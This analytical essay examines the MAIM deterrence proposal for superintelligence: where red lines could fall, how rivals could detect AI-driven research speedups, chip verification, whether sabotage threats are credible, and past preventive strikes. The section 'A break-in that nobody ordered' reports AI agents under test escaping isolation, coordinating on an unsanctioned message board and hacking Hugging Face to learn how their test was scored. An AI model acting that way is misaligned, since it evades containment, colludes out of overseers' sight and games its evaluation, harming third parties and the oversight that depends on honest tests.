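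An attack on Taiwan is a fairly good red line by these standards. China could not take the island by force without attacking, satellites would show the fleet gathering, and everyone knows what an invasion is. The line is clear even though the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond. A practical red line must also allow ordinary activity. A ban on all computers would meet Abecassis's three conditions, but no government would accept it.

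### Four places to draw the line

| Red line | Unavoidable on the way to superintelligence? | Visible to rivals? | Easy to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Perhaps not | Hardly | In words, but hard to apply |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as expert hacking | Probably | Only by testing the model | Only with an agreed test |
| A training run above a set size | Less so each year | Partly | Yes, as a number |
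| Chip production, or large concentrations of chips | For now | Mostly | Yes, as a number |

MAIM's proponents prefer the recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as fully autonomous AI research. The word "fully" causes trouble. Suppose AI systems do 95 percent of a laboratory's research 100 times faster than people did, and people still do the other 5 percent at the old speed. The work then takes

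0.05 + 0.95 / 100 ≈ 0.06

of the time it used to, so research goes about 17 times faster, provided there are enough chips for the experiments. That is faster than the tenfold recursion in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and yet the laboratory could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar problem in May 2026 with a risk report by Anthropic. METR (2026) thought the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

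A red line at dangerous capabilities has the opposite problem, because useful models cross it too. Hendrycks and colleagues list expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the critical capabilities, but they wrote in March 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests. Developers had therefore arguably crossed that line before anyone proposed MAIM, and no state bombed a data centre in response.

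Setting the line higher would not help much. Abecassis points out that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a developer who only wants a better programmer may also get a better AI researcher. Developers can't predict exactly how good their next model will be, and better tools or a little more training might later push a finished model over the line.

Even careful tests leave a lot of room for argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. On their largely software-based tasks it doubles about every 3.6 months. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time is robust, but that a systematic error in the human times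 could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours, an error that large would misdate the crossing by

log₂(2.3) × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months

either way. Two governments could look at the same model and disagree for most of a year about whether it was legal.

A red line based on the size of a training run is much easier to state. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given capability needs, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that a small amount of further training on an existing model might be enough to reach a dangerous capability. Rivals would then have little warning.

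A large training run can also finish quickly. A one-gigawatt data centre with 700,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about four days. A rival could tell from satellite pictures that the data centre was capable of such a run, but the same would be true of every other data centre of that size.

### Salami slicing and ambiguity

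A rival can also approach a red line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Abecassis expects it to be a problem for a red line on recursion because the help AI gives researchers will increase smoothly.

Figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show how smooth the increase might be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that by November 2026 AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. One of their calculations assumes 1.2 times in May, which implies that the speedup grew by about 6 percent a month. At that rate, progress would be ten times as fast as without AI after another two and a half years, and no single month would look like the start of a recursion. Lifland and colleagues expect the speedup to grow much faster than this, because better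 AI researchers help build their own successors.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

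They agree that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would achieve little, because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. But they would still start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. For instance, a Chinese official might explain that Beijing could tolerate AI systems that write code for American researchers but not ones that choose their own experiments. The United States and China have at least begun to discuss AI.

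This answers part of the objection. Talks could establish that a rival objects to the whole series of small steps, so that it would not have to justify an attack by the last step alone. But ambiguity suits cyberattacks better than recursion. If a cyberattack causes a national blackout, everyone knows something has happened, and the only doubt is about the response. With AI, there may be doubt about where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. Managers who sincerely think their laboratory is still doing AI-assisted research won't think the threat applies to them.

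### Dating a recursion from the inside

Some of the best evidence on how hard it is to detect a crossed red line comes from evaluators whom a laboratory invited in. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff into Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

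They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measurement, based on an index of test scores, gave 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

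A foreign government that could tolerate 1.3 but regarded 3 as an emergency would not have known how to respond to this result. Anthropic also had trouble with the question. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the company's report called it plausible that it had passed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But almost four months after that date, even evaluators with access to confidential data could say only that it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

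Outsiders have less evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. A rival that judged American progress by the products on sale might have missed the acceleration.

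Before the evaluators published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any inspection regime would face the same difficulty, because the evidence that best shows how fast a laboratory is moving may also help a rival move as fast.

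These measurements probably exaggerate how hard a full recursion would be to detect. A doubling in the pace of progress is easy to mistake for an unusually good year, but a tenfold speed-up would produce more than two years of ordinary progress in eleven weeks. It would probably also be visible in how the laboratory used its chips and staff. However, the clearest evidence would arrive after much of the progress had happened.

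Forecasts can't be relied on for warning either. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be sped up 1.7 times by November. After the METR assessment, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. They all now think a company will probably reach that point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

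Other results suggest that an important part of research still needs people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If a laboratory's AI systems write nearly all its code but choose poor experiments, a spy may wrongly conclude that the laboratory has started a recursion.

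### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from permitted activity to a decisive capability. The term is familiar from talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb. That gave other governments time to notice and react.

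Barnett and Scher apply the same test to AI. A threat of sabotage can work only if

detection time + decision time + disruption time < breakout time

In the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a recursion speeds up progress tenfold. If a rival fails to notice for three months, the project has made thirty months' worth of ordinary progress. If the rival's leaders then take a month to decide what to do, and their saboteurs need two weeks, the total rises to forty-five months.

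Whether that is too late depends on how big a lead would be decisive. Suppose a decisive lead is five years of ordinary progress. At ten times the usual speed, breakout takes six months, and a rival that needs four and a half months will be in time. At twenty times the usual speed, breakout takes three months, and the rival notices just as the project succeeds. In a real recursion the pace would probably keep increasing, so the project would advance further with each week the rival spent deliberating.

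METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the ordinary pace. At that rate, a project that went undetected for three months would make only six months of ordinary progress, so slow detection is much less dangerous now than it would be if AI were recursively improving itself.

Abecassis thinks that waiting for a recursion leaves almost no margin for error, because some people find it plausible that one could finish before rivals identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. In their latest forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart. That could be long enough for a rival that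 has already prepared its sabotage, but probably not for one that starts preparing only when it becomes alarmed.

### What rivals can observe

The political scientist Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the United States and China can't observe each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. He worries that American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead.

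False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, one of which is running a recursion. A rival's analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging the dangerous one and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they would flag about six sites, about five of them harmless. If the rival attacked every flagged site, it would still have a 10 percent chance of missing the dangerous one.

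Arnold thinks MAIM's proponents rely too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models and surprised senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations.

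DeepSeek's R1 is an example of inattention more than secrecy, because the company had previewed it in November 2024, two months before releasing it. R1 does show that counting chips can mislead. But a recursion would need chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments, so computing power should be a better sign of a recursion than of one clever model.

The United States and China also face different obstacles in monitoring each other. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, so China has many places to watch, but the laboratories' security is lax. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so American analysts can study them. But Arnold expects the companies to be harder to infiltrate, and they have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. MAIM requires each country to monitor the other's AI development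 well enough, and an agreement that gave them equal formal rights might still leave one of them unable to do so.

Spying on a rival's AI progress can itself raise tensions. An agent who copies files to find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence could also use them to help build a rival model, and the victim cannot tell which the agent intended. During the Cold War the superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying, but botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. Arnold doubts that either side would be so tolerant if it thought the spies were stealing superintelligence. Each side also has reason to hide or understate its progress.

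### Threats that need the information they are meant to win

Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of maiming attacks to win inspections, since states can't see rivals' AI development well. Abecassis calls this circular because a state would threaten to attack if its rival crossed a red line, but couldn't detect the crossing without the inspections the threat is meant to win.

Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten targets that have an unclear connection to dangerous AI, or no connection to AI at all. A government could threaten to attack a rival's ordinary data centres or power stations unless the rival let inspectors in. It could carry out that threat without knowing what was happening in any particular building. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. A government that gave in might also show the inspectors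 as little as it could.

Espionage gives states some information to start with, so a government that suspected one site could demand to inspect it. An owner with nothing to hide would have some reason to agree, which would make a refusal evidence of guilt, though not very reliable evidence. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors despite having destroyed most of its banned weapons, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to keep fearing them. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he still had the weapons, and invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory might turn inspectors away just to protect its trade secrets.

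### Satellites, chip records and inspectors

Trained experts can check the physical measurements behind nuclear treaties against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable method detects a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of verifying limits on chips than limits on what a model can do.

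Satellites are already good at finding large data centres because they can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to expose undeclared sites easily. They are much less useful for finding a small cluster in an ordinary building, and they can't show what the chips in a known data centre are computing. AI systems doing research and a chatbot answering customers are both trained models running on chips, so a recursion could take place in a data centre that has served customers for years.

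Chip tracking tries to account for the hardware itself, starting with sales records and inventories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements based on a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify all compute above that threshold. The analysis covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

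Timing a chip's replies to messages from a computer at a known location could also help to prove where the chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within that time proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. In practice, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the method is accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

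Export officials need similar tools to catch smugglers, and could test them before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask a buyer to return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer who has secretly shipped them abroad can't do.

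Such checks don't need to cover many chips. If a buyer has diverted 5 percent of a large stock, a request for 60 chips chosen at random has a

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

chance of including at least one missing chip. If the buyer has diverted only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent, and the official would need to ask for roughly 300 chips to get back to 95 percent.

Inspectors on site can count the chips and see how they are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but says it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. If inspectors came every three months, a laboratory could start a recursion the day after they left and, at ten times the normal speed, make thirty months of progress before the next visit. Tamper-evident cameras could confirm between visits that the chips were still there. The strictest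 audits would add continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, and would destroy sample chips to check them for hidden changes. These audits are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Chips could also enforce some limits themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that they could block connections to unapproved chips, or block unauthorised training. A lock on training would not stop already trained AI systems from doing research, but it could stop them from training a large successor. That makes it more useful against a recursion than just counting chips, as long as nobody finds a way to break it.

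AI inspectors that read a laboratory's code without leaking its secrets could in principle reveal more than other verification methods. Hendrycks and colleagues called the idea speculative in 2025 but thought it could help in the far future, when AI development might need fewer or less centralised resources. Arnold objects that such tools might not exist until after a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

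Both governments would have to trust an AI inspector, however capable it was, and each might suspect the other of training it to overlook certain things. Deciding whether research is dangerous also takes judgment, and METR found models weaker at judgment than at coding. An AI inspector would be more convincing with a narrow job, such as checking that no training run had exceeded a fixed size.

### An earlier line and its price

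Abecassis concludes that the red line should come much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. States would then deter one another from building the means to develop advanced AI, instead of trying to interrupt its development near the end. Chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide, and a limit on either is easy to state as a number. As long as superintelligence needs huge numbers of chips, nobody could reach it without crossing the line.

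An earlier line also lengthens breakout time. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A country that had to rebuild its data centres first would need years to break out, which would give rivals plenty of time to notice. This works less well once AI systems can automate research, because even a limited number of chips might then allow a quick breakout. Barnett and Scher think countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, but it would be very difficult to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

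Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier red lines. They argue that the inspections MAIM encourages could later help states enforce lines with wider safety margins. They disagree with Abecassis partly about timing. Abecassis wants states to draw the line while breakout is still slow, which means persuading them before the danger is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger itself to push states towards inspections, but by then there might be little time left to set them up.

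An earlier red line would restrict harmless AI too, because the chips that might run a recursion also run chatbots, programming tools and medical research. Abecassis accepts that his proposal would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The restrictions would have to tighten over time. Suppose a treaty limited every cluster to 10,000 chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, the limit would have to fall to about 160 chips after four years to give the same protection, and inspectors would then have to visit university departments.

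## Would the threats be believed, and would they lead to war?

A threat to enforce a red line deters a government only if it expects its rival to act on the threat, and expects to lose more from that than it would gain by crossing the line. MAIM makes it hard to meet both conditions at once. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, rivals have good reason to fight to prevent that, which makes their threats easier to believe. But a state close to building it will also accept a great deal of damage.

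### Threats against a total prize

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised this problem soon after the MAIM proposal appeared. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it yields to a threat or is successfully attacked, but that if it defies the threat, the attack might fail.

Let V be what the racing state expects to gain from superintelligence, and s the chance that sabotage stops its project. Let C be any further harm that its rival threatens, and q the chance that the rival inflicts it. Leaving aside what the project costs to run, the threat deters only if

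q × C > (1 − s) × V

If the rival threatens nothing beyond the project, C is zero, and even very reliable sabotage leaves the state some reason to continue. If sabotage would only delay the project, s is small as well, because the state still expects to finish it eventually.

If dominating the world is worth 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, the expected harm from further punishment must exceed 10 to deter the racing state. If that state sees only a one-in-five chance that its rival would carry out the punishment, the harm itself must exceed 50, half the value of dominating the world. It is hard to think of a harm that large short of a major war.

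This moves MAIM away from deterrence by denial, as Hendrycks and Khoja had classed it, and towards deterrence by punishment. A more severe punishment is also more dangerous for the state that inflicts it, so rivals may be less likely to believe the threat. Doubling the severity of the punishment (C) does not strengthen deterrence if it also halves the credibility of the threat (q).

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. If one did, they write, its defiance would confirm its hostile intentions, and others could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't say what these steps are, but once sabotage has failed, few options remain except heavier force.

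The size of V also depends on what the racing state expects its rival to do. A government that thinks its rival will carry on in secret will regard stopping as defeat, but it gives up much less if it believes the rival will stop too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat to shoot somebody who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe by standing still. A state that makes a maiming threat therefore also needs to promise that it will hold back itself.

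### Deterring the attacker

A state that threatens a maiming attack also has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation could deter such attacks. They cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which by their account left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

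A government that considers domination and nuclear war equally bad should attack only if the attack lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance of American domination and think that missile strikes would cut it to 20 percent. The strikes make sense only if they add less than 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. A cyberattack that cut the chance of domination to 27 percent and added one point to the risk of war would be easier to justify. MAIM's mildest threats are therefore the easiest to believe, but they are also the most likely to cause only a short delay.

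Commentators on both sides have started trading threats of this kind. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Among other things, the report recommends that American officials rehearse a decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. At an online event in early September, Stokes included military strikes on data centres among the options, which led to headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

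Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, replied on 5 September. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports his argument in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告* (2026). He wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. Hu said he did not want a war and thought that only the prospect of very severe consequences would prevent one. He holds no government post, but his proposal is ordinary deterrence by punishment, aimed at a would-be saboteur. Stokes himself acknowledged that strikes could draw the two countries into all-out war.

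### Self-defence or aggression?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase describes a bid for total dominance much better, and that other states could consider such a bid an act of war. On this view, a state that sabotages the rival's AI project is defending itself. They expect international norms to move toward this view as governments come to understand the danger.

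Current norms are against carrying out such threats. Most governments accept the use of force against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and building a dangerous technology is neither. But the legal position may matter less than disagreement over who the aggressor is. If Beijing regards an American attempt at recursive AI self-improvement as an act of war, and Washington regards the Chinese strike that follows as an act of war, each government can sincerely believe that the other started the conflict. If either then backed down, it would have to explain to its public why it had yielded to an aggressor.

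The RAND critics' other main worry is that poor intelligence would lead to premature strikes. Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia. He adds that a state might rush to finish building superintelligence before an attack comes, since the superintelligence could then protect it. Its rival would therefore have a reason to strike early.

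Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such mistakes could happen, but they blame the race for them. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreed ladder of milder responses would at least give such a government something to try first. They are probably right about the source of the fear. Past cases can partly show how often such fear leads to an attack, because governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes.

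### The record of preventive attack

In 1963 the Kennedy administration wanted to stop China from getting the bomb. Its envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese programme or accepting American action against it, and Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month. The United States had neither damaged nor delayed the programme. China had a hydrogen bomb by 1967, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

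American analysts had also wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it had used enriched uranium. They had known roughly where the main plants were, but not which part of the work was furthest along. Spies looking at a foreign AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium and delayed that route to a bomb, though specialists still disagree about how useful the reactor would have been for making one. Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, so the raid probably sped up Iraq's work on that route. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent and dismantled it only after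 Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The clearest success came in 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria. Israel kept quiet about the attack for years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but the country fell into civil war four years later, so it is hard to say how far the attack was responsible.

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a few months to about two years. No war followed, which supports the preference for cyberattacks under MAIM, but Iran replaced the machines and installed many more within a few years. It also built up its own force of hackers, whom American officials blamed for later attacks on American banks and the Saudi state oil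 company.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading nuclear scientists. American bombers then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks badly damaged all three sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By February 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

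These attacks delayed their targets by anything from a few months to a few years, but usually left the attackers knowing less about what the target did next. Such delays have some value to people who hope only to postpone superintelligence "for some years". But none of the states attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking China in 1964, even before China had tested a bomb, partly because it feared a wider war. No state has openly bombed the most valued strategic programme of a nuclear-armed great power.

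The Iranian case also bears on Schelling's point about promises. Iran spent two decades under threat of attack and kept enriching uranium, but did not build a bomb, perhaps partly because of the threat. In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building one, but Israel and the United States attacked three months later. A government deciding whether to halt its AI research just below another state's red line might conclude that restraint would not protect it.

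### Which state would attack?

In their RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

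The second finding is that a state that already had AGI might be better placed to attack than one that had fallen behind, because its new capabilities could make the attack more effective and the victim's retaliation less frightening. Hendrycks and colleagues' account of MAIM mostly concerns an attack on the leader by a state that has fallen behind, which has a stronger motive but weaker means. Stokes's suggestion fits the second finding fairly well, since it came from the country that believes it is ahead.

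The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four things leaders would weigh: the kind of shift in power they expect, how well an attack or other preventive measure would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its conclusion that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases further if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

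Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that the more thoroughly advisers persuade government leaders that AI will transform the world, the more likely those leaders are to consider attacking. He doesn't conclude that leaders should be kept ignorant. But this is a problem for MAIM, because its threats can't deter anybody until governments believe in the danger. If they come to believe in it and mutual restraint doesn't follow, the proposal will have raised the risk it was meant to reduce.

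Burdette and Demelash also identify conditions that would lower the risk. A state that falls behind has less reason to attack if new AI capabilities take years to reach factories and armies, because it can hope to catch up. It also has less reason to attack if its rival's data centres are dispersed and hardened, because an attack would achieve less. Mazarr relies on both points in his alternative to MAIM.

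### What Beijing seems to believe

Much depends on whether the threats would be believed, so it matters how the Chinese government currently talks about American AI. In late September 2026, just after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, it sounded fairly relaxed. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson says that China respects the American choice of term, that the advancement of AI is "an ongoing process", and that the two sides could look for consensus as it evolves.

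On 28 September another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI. According to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he presented these talks as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability". He also wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI.

This is not how a government would normally talk if it expected American AI to end its rule. However, diplomats tend to be polite after a state visit, and a government preparing covert sabotage would have good reason to sound the same. The minister of state security was more worried that month, warning of risks to Chinese infrastructure. CNAS's assessment falls between the two, finding that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, most accounts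 of official thinking in China agree that experts there do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. They expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

None of these September statements contains a threat against an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that diplomats are the wrong people to listen to, because spies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt a rival's technology, whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. That may well be true, and it would make some sabotage possible at short notice. But preparations do little to deter a rival that can't see them, and Beijing's public statements give American officials no warning about what they must not do.

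### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. No government had ordered the attack. METR's investigation, published the following month, found that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

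Hugging Face is an American company, so nobody mistook the attack for a foreign operation. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions coming from the computers of a leading American laboratory. OpenAI is also one of four AI developers given Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The paper also cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

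In such a case, an American company could truthfully say that its agents were trying to cheat in an exam, but the explanation would sound ridiculous. METR could support the explanation because it had investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. A Chinese investigator would have to take the word of the company or an American evaluator.

MAIM would make such an accident more dangerous in one respect. Its supporters want states to use limited cyberattacks as messages, so a government that shared this view would look for a message in any serious intrusion, and might decide that it had been warned and should send a warning back. If accidental break-ins became common, governments would presumably become slower to blame one another. Deliberate sabotage would then be less likely to start a war, but it would also be harder to recognise as a warning, and a state caught doing it could blame its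 runaway agents.

Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about how the speed of the race affects risks of this kind. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which nobody is sure what rivals can do, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. The Hugging Face attack fits Brundage's argument better, since it began with a laboratory losing track of its own test. But it also supports one of Kreps's points, that outsiders need to know enough about a project to tell an accident from a deliberate operation.

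### Restraint and reassurance

In the same volume, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology. Retaliation is difficult when the attack is covert, since the victim may not know whom to punish. The third method works even against an attacker the victim couldn't identify, because it reduces the motive to attack.

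Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, emphasizes this third approach most. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others, and would work with China on dangers both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr expects a series of separate AI emergencies over the next few years, few of them caused by a great power. The two countries' threats to destroy each other's data centres would not help with most of these.

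His plan relies on deterrence as well as goodwill. The United States would invest in AI, harden its data centres and keep the ability to retaliate by many different means, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack. This makes the plan's reassurance less risky, since a broken promise would not be fatal. The plan works best if AI advances gradually, as he expects. If a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, China would be relying on an American promise when the United States was most tempted to break it.

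Patell and Guest define restraint as a state's decision not to threaten other states' survival, even when its AI would make that easy. They give two reasons why a promise of restraint is hard to believe. First, a penalty for breaking the promise would matter less as the state grew more powerful. A penalty of $100 billion would hurt today, but might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Second, intentions change. A president's promise may not bind the next president, and the same president may feel differently once dominance is within reach.

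Restraint looks more achievable once they allow for uncertainty. An adversary may doubt that AI can give anybody a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Suppose it puts the chances at 50, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the one before. The overall danger is then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 percent

If the adversary would go to war over any danger above 10 percent, the United States has to bring the last figure down from 50 percent to below about 33 percent. If the adversary were certain of the first two, the United States would have to bring it below 10 percent, which would take far stronger guarantees. It is therefore better to start offering guarantees early, while foreign governments still doubt the first two.

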